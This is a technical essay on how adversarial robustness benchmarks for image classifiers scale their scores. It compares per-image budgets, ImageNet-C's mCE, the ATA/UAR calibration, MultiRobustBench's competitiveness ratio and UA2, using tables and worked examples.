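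### One budget for a dataset or a limit for each image

Benchmarks normally give every image the same budget, but the safe limit varies widely between images. Suppose that covering an object takes an average change of 0.3 in each of its color values. That is an L2 change of about 10 for an object of 20 by 20 pixels and about 78 for one of 150 by 150 pixels. An L2 budget of 12 could erase the first object but would leave most of the second intact. The same is true of overlays, since a few snowflakes can hide a distant bird but not a bus.

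With a single budget, the share of images whose label an attacker could change is

q(ε) = share of images with ε*(x) ≤ ε.

No classifier can agree with people on every distortion within a budget ε for more than 1 − q(ε) of the images. On the digits altered by hand, q(0.4) was at least 88 percent, so a classifier could achieve this on at most 12 percent of them. A researcher can make q small by choosing a budget too small to change how people label even the most easily altered images, but that budget may be too weak to test the others.

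The alternative is to give each image its own limit c(x), set below ε*(x), and to count the classifier as correct only if it is right on every image in

S(A, min(ε, c(x)), x).

The attack then uses the full budget on robust images and a smaller one on fragile images. The obstacle is the cost of finding c(x). With four raters, five budgets and eight attacks, each image needs 160 labels. At the 5 cents per label that Kaufmann and colleagues paid, labeling the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would cost $400,000, and a sample of 1,000 images would cost $8,000. Even then, raters would see only the images that each attack found, and they might label another image within the same limit differently.

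Filtering after the attack, as Bartoldson and colleagues do, takes less human effort because people look at each image once. It works best as a correction for a single network. If researchers filter separately for each defense, they score the defenses on different test sets, but if they reuse one list of invalid images, it may miss images spoiled by an attack on another defense. They would also need to check a sample of the images that the network got right, because removing invalid images only from its errors can never lower its score.

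## Matching budgets by the accuracy of models trained on the attack

Researchers can directly measure how hard an attack is to resist by training a network against it and counting the images the network still gets wrong. The attack's visibility doesn't determine this difficulty, and neither does whether people can still name the object. The method needs no human raters, but it takes a lot of computation, and the results hold only for the kind of network tested and the way it was trained.

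### The precedent in ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, had a similar problem when they built ImageNet-C. Its 15 kinds of random corruption differ in difficulty; fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. They therefore divided each network's errors by AlexNet's. Let E(s, c) be the share of images with corruption c at strength s that a network mislabels. Its corruption error is

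CE_c = 100 · Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where both sums run over the five strengths. The mean over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 57 on brightness, 89 on glass blur and 76.7 overall. The same formula appears in their preprint from the year before, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018).

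The choice of baseline can change how networks rank, because a corruption counts for more if the baseline makes few errors on it. Any baseline still gives a usable score, and Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong. Suppose that network A mislabels 50 percent of foggy images and 30 percent of brightened ones, and network B mislabels 60 and 22 percent. With a baseline that is always wrong, the scores are the plain averages of the errors, 40 for A and 41 for B, so A is slightly better. With a baseline that mislabels 80 percent of the foggy images and 40 percent of the brightened ones, the scores are 68.8 for A and 65 for B, so B is better.

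The verdict also depends on whether the score includes errors that a network makes without any corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on unaltered images before dividing:

Relative CE_c = 100 · Σₛ (E(s, c) − E_clean) / Σₛ (E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean).

The ResNet-50 averages 105.0 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, mostly because it also makes fewer errors on clean ones.

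Other researchers can reuse AlexNet's published errors as long as they prepare the images the same way. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), which tests a training method on ImageNet-C, notes that papers have used slightly different pipelines. It takes its AlexNet numbers and its data preparation from the same earlier paper.

An ordinary network such as AlexNet is a poor reference for optimized attacks. In the tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, an undefended ResNet-50 labels 0.0 percent of ImageNet images correctly under an L∞ attack of 4/255. Its error can't rise further at 8/255 or 16/255, so all three attacks would appear equally strong if measured by its error. To distinguish them, a researcher needs a reference network trained against the attack.

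### From doubling budgets to six matched ones

Kang and colleagues trained such networks on ImageNet-100 with ResNet-50 for ten attacks, and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-56 for a smaller set. They used the following procedure for each attack A.

1. Choose a smallest budget, ε_min, at which a network trained against the attack does almost as well under attack as an ordinary network does on unaltered images. For ImageNet-100 this means within 3 points of 87 percent.
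2. Keep doubling the budget and train a new network each time. Stop at ε_max, where the trained network's accuracy drops below 25 percent or people can no longer recognize the images.
3. Attack every trained network at every budget. The best accuracy at budget ε is the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε) = max over ε′ of Acc(A, ε, M_ε′), where M_ε′ is the network trained with budgets up to ε′.
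4. Keep the six budgets ε₁ to ε₆ whose ATA values are closest to those of L∞ at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which means the six with the smallest sum Σₖ |ATA(A, εₖ) − ATA(L∞, 2^(k−1))|.

The network that performs best against a given budget was usually trained with a larger maximum budget, because most of the random budgets used in training are below the maximum.

L1, L1-JPEG, Fog and Snow still have ATA values between 36.1 and 64.7 percent at their largest budgets, above the 25 percent limit. By the stopping rule, the search for these attacks must have ended because they reached the limit of what people can recognize. OpenAI describes checking this by examining the attacked images, which leaves room for judgment. On CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues raised the accuracy limit to 40 percent because there are only ten classes.

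Selecting six budgets addresses a problem that Kang and colleagues raised in their earlier paper. There they kept every doubling of ε and warned that strength may not grow with ε in the same way for every attack, so they drew only conclusions that would hold however strength grew. Gabor's ATA, for example, falls only from 79.8 to 66.2 percent between budgets of 25 and 400. Including the three doublings in between would raise its average ATA from 61.5 percent to between 63.1 and 67.6 percent, and the attack would look weaker only because so many of its budgets lie in a range where ATA changes little.

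The table gives the six ImageNet-100 budgets for each attack, with ATA percentages in parentheses. The three JPEG attacks use different norms to limit the change to the JPEG coefficients, and the L∞ version appears as "JPEG" in earlier tables.

| Attack | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ | Mean ATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 (84.6) | 2 (82.1) | 4 (76.2) | 8 (66.9) | 16 (40.1) | 32 (12.9) | 60.5 |
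| L2 | 150 (85.0) | 300 (83.5) | 600 (79.6) | 1,200 (72.6) | 2,400 (59.1) | 4,800 (19.9) | 66.6 |
| L1 | 9,562.5 (84.4) | 19,125 (82.7) | 76,500 (76.3) | 153,000 (68.9) | 306,000 (56.4) | 612,000 (36.1) | 67.5 |
| L∞-JPEG | 0.0625 (85.0) | 0.125 (83.2) | 0.25 (79.3) | 0.5 (72.8) | 1 (34.8) | 2 (1.1) | 59.4 |
| L2-JPEG | 8 (84.8) | 16 (82.5) | 32 (78.9) | 64 (72.3) | 128 (47.5) | 256 (3.4) | 61.6 |
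| L1-JPEG | 256 (84.8) | 1,024 (81.8) | 4,096 (76.2) | 16,384 (67.1) | 65,536 (46.4) | 131,072 (41.8) | 66.4 |
| Elastic | 0.25 (85.9) | 0.5 (83.2) | 2 (78.1) | 4 (75.6) | 8 (57.0) | 16 (22.5) | 67.1 |
| Fog | 128 (85.8) | 256 (83.8) | 512 (79.0) | 2,048 (68.4) | 4,096 (67.9) | 8,192 (64.7) | 74.9 |
| Snow | 0.0625 (84.0) | 0.125 (81.1) | 0.25 (77.7) | 2 (65.6) | 4 (59.5) | 8 (41.2) | 68.2 |
| Gabor | 6.25 (84.0) | 12.5 (79.8) | 25 (79.8) | 400 (66.2) | 800 (44.7) | 1,600 (14.6) | 61.5 |

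At the four smaller budgets, every attack is within 9 points of L∞. The match is much worse at the two larger budgets, where Fog exceeds L∞ by 28 and 52 points. Gabor matches L∞ best overall, with an average gap of 2.3 points, compared with 14.5 for Fog.

The CIFAR-10 table covers six attacks. Kang and colleagues had trouble training networks against L1 and L2 attacks with budgets larger than those in the table, and suspect this is because the images are small.

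| Attack | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ | Mean ATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 (91.0) | 2 (87.8) | 4 (81.6) | 8 (71.3) | 16 (46.5) | 32 (23.1) | 66.9 |
| L2 | 40 (90.1) | 80 (86.4) | 160 (79.6) | 320 (67.3) | 640 (49.9) | 2,560 (17.3) | 65.1 |
| L1 | 195 (92.2) | 390 (90.0) | 780 (83.2) | 1,560 (73.8) | 6,240 (47.4) | 24,960 (35.3) | 70.3 |
| L∞-JPEG | 0.03125 (89.7) | 0.0625 (87.0) | 0.125 (83.1) | 0.25 (78.6) | 0.5 (69.7) | 1 (35.4) | 73.9 |
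| L1-JPEG | 2 (91.4) | 8 (88.1) | 64 (80.2) | 256 (68.9) | 512 (56.3) | 1,024 (37.7) | 70.4 |
| Elastic | 0.125 (87.4) | 0.25 (81.3) | 0.5 (72.1) | 1 (58.2) | 2 (45.4) | 8 (27.8) | 62.0 |

### Finding an equally hard budget

Suppose a researcher wants the L2 budget that is as hard on ImageNet-100 as an L∞ budget of 8, where the ATA is 66.9 percent. The L2 attack has an ATA of 72.6 percent at 1,200 and 59.1 percent at 2,400. If the ATA falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the budget rises, the matching budget is

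ε = 1,200 · 2^((72.6 − 66.9) / (72.6 − 59.1)) ≈ 1,200 · 2^0.42 ≈ 1,600.

The doubling grid has no budget between 1,200 and 2,400, so Kang and colleagues' method pairs L∞ at 8 with L2 at 1,200. A researcher who instead took the smallest budget on the grid that makes the L2 attack at least as hard as the L∞ attack would choose 2,400. The two choices differ by a factor of two only because each budget on the grid is double the previous one.

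The next table repeats the interpolation for other attacks. For comparison, it also gives the budget that the published calibration pairs with L∞ at 8.

| Attack | Published ε₄ | ATA at ε₄ | Interpolated budget for an ATA of 66.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1,200 | 72.6% | 1,600 |
| L1 | 153,000 | 68.9% | 171,000 |
| L∞-JPEG | 0.5 | 72.8% | 0.56 |
| Elastic | 4 | 75.6% | 5.5 |
| Fog | 2,048 | 68.4% | 5,100 |
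| Snow | 2 | 65.6% | 1.6 |
| Gabor | 400 | 66.2% | 350 |

The Snow and Gabor figures are rough because the neighboring budgets in the published table are 8 and 16 times apart. The Fog figure is uncertain because the curve is so flat. The ImageNet-100 validation set has 5,000 images, so an accuracy of 66.9 percent has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. An error of that size would shift the L2 budget by about 7 percent, but it could put the Fog budget anywhere from 2,700 to 6,700. Other sources of error seem small. Kang and colleagues repeated part of the training with different random seeds, and separately cut the number of attack steps from 200 to 50. The results changed little in either case.

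On ImageNet-100, the matching L2 budget is roughly 200 times the L∞ budget: L∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 correspond to L2 budgets of about 385, 840, 1,600 and 3,360. On CIFAR-10, the factor is about 32 for L∞ budgets of 2, 4 and 8. With color values scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 is therefore about as hard on CIFAR-10 as an L2 budget of 1.0, twice the customary 0.5.

That is also the L2 size of a typical random point in the L∞ ball, so one of the purely geometric rules for pairing budgets happens to work well here. On ImageNet-100, the same rule gives 1,790 for an L∞ budget of 8, about 11 percent above the interpolated figure. It works less well for an L∞ budget of 16 on CIFAR-10, where it gives about 510 and interpolation gives 740, although the interpolation there is between budgets that differ by a factor of four.

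Calibrating a new attack takes a lot of computation. Kang and colleagues estimate that adversarially training one ImageNet-100 network takes 192 GPU-hours or more, and that one evaluation takes 1 GPU-hour. An attack with seven doubling budgets needs seven trained networks and 49 evaluations, or about 1,400 GPU-hours. Once the ATA values exist, anyone can score a new defense on that attack with six evaluations. Kang and colleagues released their trained networks, both calibration tables and a program for choosing the six budgets for a new attack.

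### UAR and mUAR

Because the matches are imperfect, Kang and colleagues also divide by the ATA values. The Unforeseen Attack Robustness of a model M against attack A (later Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness) is

UAR(A, M) = 100 · [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)].

Because UAR divides accuracy by mean ATA, a defense that averages 30 percent accuracy over the six budgets scores 40 against Fog, where the mean ATA is 74.9, and 51 against L∞-JPEG, where it is 59.4.

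OpenAI explains that a UAR near 100 means a defense performs about as well as one with prior knowledge of the attack. The standard is a little higher than that, because the best accuracy at each budget can come from a different network. Kang and colleagues report that a network trained against Elastic with a budget of 8 has a UAR of 91 against Elastic, while networks trained with budgets of 4 and 2 have UARs of 81 and 68. A new defense is compared at each budget with the network that does best there, and it can score above 100 if it beats those networks.

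The mean UAR, or mUAR, averages these scores over a set 𝒜 of attacks:

mUAR(M) = (1/|𝒜|) · Σ UAR(A, M), summed over the attacks A in 𝒜.

Kang and colleagues' version weights six attacks equally, so the choice of attacks affects the result even when their budgets match perfectly. They found that models' UAR scores against the three pixel norms were highly correlated, as were those against Fog, Gabor and Snow. A mean over L1, L2, L∞ and Elastic would therefore count much the same information about pixel attacks three times. In their 2019 version, they recommend L1, L2-JPEG, Elastic and Fog as a more varied starting set.

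The published ATA values are valid denominators only for attacks run the same way. Kang and colleagues choose a wrong label at random for each image and try to make the network give that label. Making it give any wrong label is easier. A researcher who used the easier attack on a new defense and divided by the published values would make the defense look worse than it is. But Kang and colleagues recommend using their values for other architectures, so that everyone divides by the same numbers.

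Kaufmann and colleagues dropped ATA and UAR when they rewrote the paper in 2023. Both versions are online under the same title, but only the earlier one has the calibration tables. The revision's score, UA2, uses no reference model, which makes new attacks much easier to add. But attacks that leave networks more accurate contribute more to the score. For the ConvNeXt trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255, Wood supplies more than a quarter of the UA2 score and Kaleidoscope about 1 percent.

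### The competitiveness ratio in MultiRobustBench

Dai and colleagues returned to using reference models in their CIFAR-10 benchmark, which has nine attacks: L1, L2, L∞, StAdv, ReColorAdv, Elastic, L∞-JPEG, L1-JPEG and an LPIPS attack that succeeds if either PPGD or LPA does. Each attack has 20 budgets, for a total of 180 combinations of attack and budget, plus one case with no attack. The largest budgets include 30 for L1, 2.5 for L2, 20 for L1-JPEG and 0.5 for LPIPS.

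To save time, they use binary search to find the smallest of the 20 budgets at which the model gets each image wrong. This takes at most five attacks per image instead of 20. The robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose smallest successful budget is larger than ε.

In theory, the reference for an attack P at a given budget is acc*(P), the best accuracy any permitted model can reach. This value is unknown, so Dai and colleagues train ResNet-18 networks directly on P and use their average accuracy over three runs. Kang and colleagues instead use the best result among networks trained with different budgets. A maximum tends to be higher than an average, so the same defense would probably look slightly worse under Kang and colleagues' method.

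The reference networks also supply the strength function,

s(P) = min over h of err(h, P) = 1 − acc*(P),

where h ranges over the permitted models and err is the share of attacked images that a model gets wrong. A researcher could use s to choose matching budgets, but Dai and colleagues use it only for their stability constant, which measures how much a defense's accuracy changes between attacks of similar strength.

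For the competitiveness ratio, they divide a defense's accuracy by acc* separately for every combination of attack and budget. If K is the set of all these combinations, the average and worst-case competitiveness ratios of a defense h are

CR_avg(h) = 100 · (1/|K|) · Σ acc(h, P) / acc*(P), summed over all P in K,

CR_worst(h) = 100 · the smallest value of acc(h, P) / acc*(P) for any P in K.

Here is a made-up example with three attacks at one budget each.

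| Attack | Defense | Reference | Ratio × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 64% | 80% | 80 |
| Elastic | 9% | 60% | 15 |
| L∞-JPEG | 12% | 20% | 60 |

The average ratio is 51.7 and the lowest is 15. The defense's raw accuracy is similarly low on JPEG (12 percent) and Elastic (9 percent), but the ratios show that it is weak mainly on Elastic, where another network reaches 60 percent.

Dai and colleagues also consider combining the accuracies before dividing. In the example, the sum of the defense's accuracies divided by the sum of the reference accuracies gives 85/160, or 53.1. The defense's lowest accuracy divided by the lowest reference accuracy gives 9/20, or 45, three times the worst-case ratio. This second score divides the result on Elastic by the reference for JPEG, so it doesn't compare the defense with the reference on any single attack. It is never lower than CR_worst, because dividing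 by the smallest reference accuracy gives the largest possible result. Dai and colleagues prefer separate ratios because each one compares a defense with the best known result on the same attack. On their leaderboard, dividing the sums left the order of the top three defenses unchanged, but dividing the lowest accuracies reversed it.

They object that mUAR weights every attack equally, so differences in difficulty can still bias it. But CR_avg also weights the nine attacks equally, since each contributes 20 budgets, and both scores divide by a reference for each attack. The scores differ in how they weight the budgets within an attack.

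### Ratio of sums or mean of ratios

UAR adds up the accuracies over all six budgets before dividing, so it is a ratio of sums. CR_avg divides at each budget and then averages, so it is a mean of ratios. Some algebra shows how they are related. UAR is also an average of the ratios at the six budgets, but a weighted one:

UAR(A, M) = 100 · Σₖ wₖ · Acc(A, εₖ, M) / ATA(A, εₖ), with wₖ = ATA(A, εₖ) / Σⱼ ATA(A, εⱼ).

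Budgets at which the reference has higher accuracy therefore count for more. A plain mean of ratios would give each of the six budgets a weight of 1/6.

The difference is greatest where the reference almost always fails. Against L∞-JPEG at a budget of 2, the ATA is 1.1 percent, about the same as random guessing among 100 classes. This budget has a weight of 0.3 percent in UAR, compared with 16.7 percent in a mean of ratios.

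Suppose two defenses match the reference at the other five budgets, but at a budget of 2 one scores 1.1 percent and the other 3.3 percent. The gap is 110 of the 5,000 validation images. With a ratio of sums, the better defense gains 2.2/356.2, or about 0.6 points. With a mean of ratios, its ratio at that budget is 3 instead of 1, and its score rises from 100 to 133.

A gain of this size can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose defense P reaches 80 percent of the reference accuracy at every budget, while defense Q reaches 70 percent of it at the first five budgets and has 3.3 percent accuracy at the last. P scores 80 with either a ratio of sums or a mean of ratios. Q scores 70.7 with the ratio of sums but 108.3 with the mean of ratios, even though it is worse than P at the first five budgets and both defenses fail on more than 96 percent of images at the last.

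Taking the worst ratio avoids this inflation, but it can make the score too low. A defense with no correct answers at that budget would get a worst-case score of 0, even though the reference was right on only 1.1 percent of images.

The ratio of sums also has a weakness, because weak attacks dominate the score. For L∞ on ImageNet-100, the budgets of 1, 2 and 4 account for 67 percent of the total weight. A defense that matches the reference at these three budgets and gets every image wrong at 8, 16 and 32 would have a UAR of 67, but the mean of its ratios would be 50. A researcher who cares mainly about strong attacks might reasonably prefer the mean of ratios, provided the reference does much better than guessing at every budget in the average.

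Dividing errors instead of accuracies, as ImageNet-C does, makes the ratios unstable at small budgets instead of large ones. At the largest L∞-JPEG budget, the defense that scores 3.3 percent has an error of 96.7 percent, and the reference has an error of 98.9 percent. The ratio is 0.98, so those 110 images barely affect it. At the smallest budget, the reference gets only 15 percent of the images wrong, so a defense that gets 30 percent wrong would have a ratio of 2. ImageNet-C limits this effect by summing the errors over all five strengths before dividing, as UAR does with accuracies.

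## Where reference models give a misleading scale

Dividing a defense's accuracy by that of a reference model makes sense if three premises hold:

1. Training a network on an attack brings it close to the best accuracy that any network can reach under that attack.
2. The best reachable accuracy measures how hard the attack is.
3. Scores adjusted for this difficulty are comparable from one attack to another.

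Published results give reasons to doubt all three. Let a* be the best reachable accuracy under an attack at a given budget, and r the accuracy of the reference model. A defense with accuracy a then scores

100 · a / r = 100 · (a / a*) · (a* / r).

The score a/r is the product of a/a*, which a researcher wants to know, and a*/r, which is 1 if the reference is as good as possible and grows as the reference gets worse. A worse reference raises every defense's score on that attack by the same proportion. This doesn't change the order of the defenses on that attack, but it gives the attack more weight in an average over several attacks.

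### Scores above 100

No permitted network can do better than a*, so if one scores above 100, the reference must have fallen short of a*. Laidlaw and colleagues found such cases on CIFAR-10. They trained one ResNet-50 on StAdv and another on ReColorAdv, then tested each on the attack it was trained on. Two PAT networks, trained on neither attack, beat these attack-specific networks in three of four comparisons.

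The researchers suspected that the specialists had seen too narrow a range of changes, so they trained two more with twice the budget. The table gives each network's accuracy at the original test budget. The scores use either the original or the double-budget specialist as the reference.

| Network | StAdv accuracy | Score, original reference | Score, double-budget reference | ReColorAdv accuracy | Score, original reference | Score, double-budget reference |
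|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, original budget | 53.9% | 100 | 71 | 65.0% | 100 | 80 |
| Specialist, double budget | 76.1% | 141 | 100 | 81.2% | 125 | 100 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 46.4% | 86 | 61 | 71.0% | 109 | 87 |
| PAT, AlexNet distances | 64.5% | 120 | 85 | 67.5% | 104 | 83 |

Analytics India Magazine's explanation of UAR treats a score above 100 as a sign that a defense outperforms adversarial training. That interpretation would be wrong for the 120 here, because a specialist with a larger training budget easily beats PAT. The larger budget lowered the specialists' accuracy on unaltered images by only 2.3 and 1.4 points. Laidlaw and colleagues tried no budget more than double the original, so the best reachable accuracy could be higher.

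Improving the references can also change a ranking. One network in the same paper was trained on whichever of four attacks did the most damage to each image. With the original references, it averages 86.2 over StAdv and ReColorAdv, and a PAT network with an AlexNet budget of 0.7 averages 85.8. With the double-budget references, the same two networks average 65.6 and 65.8, so their order reverses, though both margins are tiny.

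On ImageNet-100, no PAT network beat a specialist. The one trained with AlexNet distances tied with the L2 specialist at 41.0 percent and reached between 59 and 84 percent of the reference accuracy on the other four attacks. But these references may also be well short of a*, with the PAT networks further behind, so scores below 100 don't prove that the references are good.

Kang and colleagues guard against this problem by taking the best accuracy over several training budgets, and their results show why that matters. They report a UAR of 72.1 against L∞ attacks for a network trained on L∞ attacks with a budget of 4, and 80.4 for one trained on L2 attacks with a budget of 4,800. The L2-trained network did better, despite having no training on L∞ attacks, because its training attacks were stronger.

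No single network in the study meets the standard set by taking the maximum. The best L∞-trained network has a UAR of 89.1 on L∞, and the best L2-trained one has 88.5 on L2. A new defense with a UAR of 92 on L∞ would therefore beat every L∞-trained network in the study, even though a score below 100 makes it look worse than them.

Dai and colleagues instead train their references directly on the attack they test. Their StAdv and ReColorAdv references could thus be too low for the same reason as the original specialists. But they also save each reference at the point in training where it has the highest robust accuracy on the test set, which makes its measured accuracy slightly higher than it would be on new images.

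### Recipe, data and architecture

A reference depends on the training method as well as the training budget. Under L∞ attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues measured 49.0 percent accuracy for ordinary adversarial training and 52.5 percent for TRADES, a variant that penalizes a network for giving different outputs on an image and its attacked copy. If the ordinary network is the reference, TRADES scores 107.

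Even a minor training shortcut can change a reference model's accuracy enough to distort the scale. To preserve accuracy on unaltered images, Laidlaw and colleagues normally attack only the training images that the network already labels correctly. When they attacked every image instead, the accuracy of self-bounded PAT under PPGD rose from 13.1 to 24.5 percent, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.4 to 74.5 percent. A defense with 20 percent accuracy under PPGD would score 153 relative to the network trained with the shortcut and 82 relative to the one trained without it.

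References also go out of date as researchers build better networks. The best CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues tested in 2024 kept 73.71 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Laidlaw and colleagues measured 49.0 percent with the same attack suite and budget, so the newer network would score about 150 against that reference.

The attacker's goal must also match. Dividing 73.71 by Kang and colleagues' ATA of 71.3 percent at the same L∞ budget gives only 103. It would be wrong to conclude from this that networks had barely improved since 2019, because Kang and colleagues' attacker had to produce one particular wrong label.

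More data or larger networks would probably not raise all the references' scores evenly. Dai and colleagues added a million synthetic images to PAT training. Worst-case scores improved for the pixel, JPEG and LPIPS attacks, but fell substantially for StAdv and ReColorAdv. Larger networks tended to do better on StAdv and ReColorAdv and worse on the other attacks. These networks had trained on LPIPS attacks, so specialists might respond differently. If they responded similarly, a new set of references would change each attack's weight as well as the general level of the scores.

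### What a low reference can mean

If an attack hides the object so completely that nobody could name it, every network will have low accuracy, and dividing by a low reference accuracy is fair. But the reference accuracy can also be low because training on the attack worked badly. Dividing by it then hides a weakness that all the defenses share.

LPA is an example. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues tested it against a network trained on LPIPS-limited attacks. The network kept 1.6 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and none at a budget of 1. At those budgets, people noticed a difference from the original in only 27 and 45 percent of trials, so the objects must usually have remained recognizable. The network failed because its training was inadequate, not because the attack had removed the information. The normalized score is undefined at the larger budget because it requires dividing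 by zero. At the smaller budget, a defense with 3.2 percent accuracy would score 200.

When the reference accuracy is low, even a program that ignores the image can score high. CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in each of its ten classes, so a program that always answers "frog" is right 10 percent of the time under any attack. One of the PAT networks from the same paper has 4.9 percent accuracy under LPA at a budget of 0.5, and with that network as the reference, the program would score 204.

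Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the accuracy of guessing. With C equally common classes, the corrected score is

100 · (a − 1/C) / (r − 1/C).

The frog program then scores zero wherever the reference does better than chance. On CIFAR-10, a defense with 12 percent accuracy and a reference with 20 percent would score 20 instead of 60. The correction becomes unreliable as r approaches 1/C, so researchers would still need to exclude budgets at which the reference does little better than chance.

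Even when training works well, the reference model's accuracy under attack reflects both the clean accuracy lost in training and the accuracy lost to the attack. At the medium ImageNet-100 budgets, the StAdv specialist keeps 65.3 percent accuracy and the ReColorAdv specialist 69.3 percent, so StAdv looks slightly harder. But the StAdv specialist labels only 77.1 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 90.1 percent for the ReColorAdv specialist, so the StAdv attack itself removes 11.8 points and the ReColorAdv attack 20.8. There is a case for counting the clean accuracy lost in training, because a defender does lose it, but which attack is harder depends on whether one counts it.

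### When the attack searches badly

A reference's accuracy also depends on how well the attacker searches. If the search fails against the reference but works against other networks, r is too high and every defense looks worse than it should. A defense's score can also be far too high when the search works against the reference but fails against that defense.

Kaufmann and colleagues found the second kind of failure when they attacked DINOv2 on ImageNet-100. The table compares DINOv2 with a ResNet-50 trained on L∞ attacks of 8/255, which is the reference model here. The stronger search combines two improved versions of PGD.

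| L∞ budget | Search | DINOv2 | L∞-trained ResNet-50 | Score of DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Plain PGD | 42.3% | 64.5% | 66 |
| 4/255 | Plain PGD | 39.7% | 45.7% | 87 |
| 8/255 | Plain PGD | 37.7% | 15.7% | 240 |
| 8/255 | Stronger search | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0 |

Under plain PGD, DINOv2 seems to improve relative to the reference as the budget grows, because the attack is effective only against the reference. The stronger search reduced DINOv2 to 0.0 percent at the two smaller budgets as well. It lowered the reference's accuracy by only a point or two at each budget, so testing the reference alone would not have exposed the problem. A score above 100 is therefore a good reason to run a stronger attack on the defense, as well as to train a better reference.

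### Equal difficulty and the Fog plateau

Even when the references are good and the searches work, two attacks that are equally hard for specialists can differ in other ways that matter, such as how noticeable they are to people. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, the L∞ attack at a budget of 4 succeeded on 44.3 percent of ImageNet-100 images, and the JPEG attack at a budget of 0.25 succeeded on 44.0 percent. People noticed the L∞ changes in 11 percent of trials and the JPEG changes in 51 percent. Matching on specialists' accuracy would therefore pair two settings that matching on perceptibility would separate.

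Fog is a more awkward problem because its ATA in Kang and colleagues' calibration table levels off at 64.7 percent even though its budget quadruples over the last two steps, while the ATA for L∞ falls to 12.9 percent.

A defense with exactly 50 percent accuracy at all six budgets of both attacks would have a UAR of 83 on L∞ and 67 on Fog. The lower Fog score is arguably appropriate, since specialists do better on Fog and the same 50 percent is less impressive there. The L∞ score, however, averages over very different results. The defense is far behind the reference at the smallest L∞ budget and has almost four times the reference's accuracy at the largest, while on Fog it is moderately behind throughout. Taking the mean of the six accuracy ratios instead would give 129 for L∞ and 68 for Fog, so the gap between the two scores depends heavily on the averaging rule.

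Over the four smaller budgets, where the calibration works, the defense's UAR is 65 on L∞ and 63 on Fog, so most of the gap comes from the two budgets that don't match. Dropping those two would make the scores more comparable but leave the strongest attacks untested.

The reason Fog levels off is unclear. A network trained on it may learn to recognize and disregard the artificial clouds, so that thicker fog would do little extra harm. The attack may also be bad at finding harmful fog patterns against such a network. Kang and colleagues got similar results with 50 and 200 search steps, so adding steps would probably not help. The search could still have other faults.

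Kang and colleagues found that L2 training substantially improved UAR on every attack except Fog. Fog is thus fairly easy for a network trained against it and hard for one that wasn't, but ATA measures only the difficulty after that training. Dividing by ATA makes sense for measuring how much of the benefit of training against an attack a defense achieves without that training, but not for measuring how dangerous the attack is to someone who did not expect it.

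### Frozen references

Kang and colleagues advise using their ResNet-50 and ResNet-56 values for every architecture. This prevents a research group from getting higher scores for its defense by training its own reference models badly. It also means that scores from 2020 and 2026 have the same denominator.

Dai and colleagues chose ResNet-18 partly because it trains quickly and partly because they want the scores to reflect better architectures. If the reference model grew along with the defense, a larger network could raise both accuracies and leave their ratio unchanged.

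These are good arguments for a fixed unit, but fixing the unit doesn't preserve the meaning of a score of 100. With the 2019 values, a UAR near 100 means only that a defense does about as well as the ResNet-50 specialists of 2019 did, not that it does as well as training on the attack would do today.

With fixed references, a defense also gets credit for gains that come from data. Dai and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained using PAT with the extra million images, reached an average competitiveness ratio of 69.14, compared with 67.76 for the best published defense on their leaderboard. They describe the 69.14 as a new best, but they used weaker pixel attacks in that experiment and say its scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's. Within the experiment, however, the extra images clearly raised the score with the same training method.

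References that match each defense in architecture and data would separate the effect of the defense's method from the effects of those resources, but training them would take a lot of compute. In Dai and colleagues' setup, a new attack with 20 budgets and three training runs per budget appears to need 60 networks, and matched references would require a new set for every architecture. Each network takes much more compute to train on larger images. Laidlaw and colleagues needed about five days on four GPUs to train one self-bounded PAT network on ImageNet-100.

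A compromise that takes less work is to publish raw accuracies together with a dated set of references. Anyone could then recalculate old scores after someone trains a better specialist, without attacking the old defenses again. The reference for each attack and budget could also be the highest accuracy that any tested network has reached, including the defenses. This reference would be closer to the definition of a* and keep scores from exceeding 100, although every new record would lower the older scores. It would still require reliable attacks, because otherwise DINOv2's spurious 37.7 percent would have become the reference.

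### From UAR to UA2

The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA avoids these problems by not dividing at all. Kaufmann and colleagues give no reason for dropping the reference models, but doing so saves considerable compute. Training one for each of their eight attacks at each of three levels would require 24 models. If each took about 480 GPU-hours, as Laidlaw and colleagues' PAT network did on ImageNet-100, the total would be about 11,500 GPU-hours. Training on the full ImageNet would probably take longer, since it has roughly ten times as many training images.

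UA2 is a plain mean of accuracies, so it can't exceed 100, never divides by zero and doesn't depend on anyone's training recipe. But it treats 100 percent as an equally reasonable goal under every attack, because it gives the same result as dividing each accuracy by that of a reference model that is always right. If the best possible network could reach 90 percent under Wood and only 30 percent under Kaleidoscope, UA2 would not adjust for the difference.

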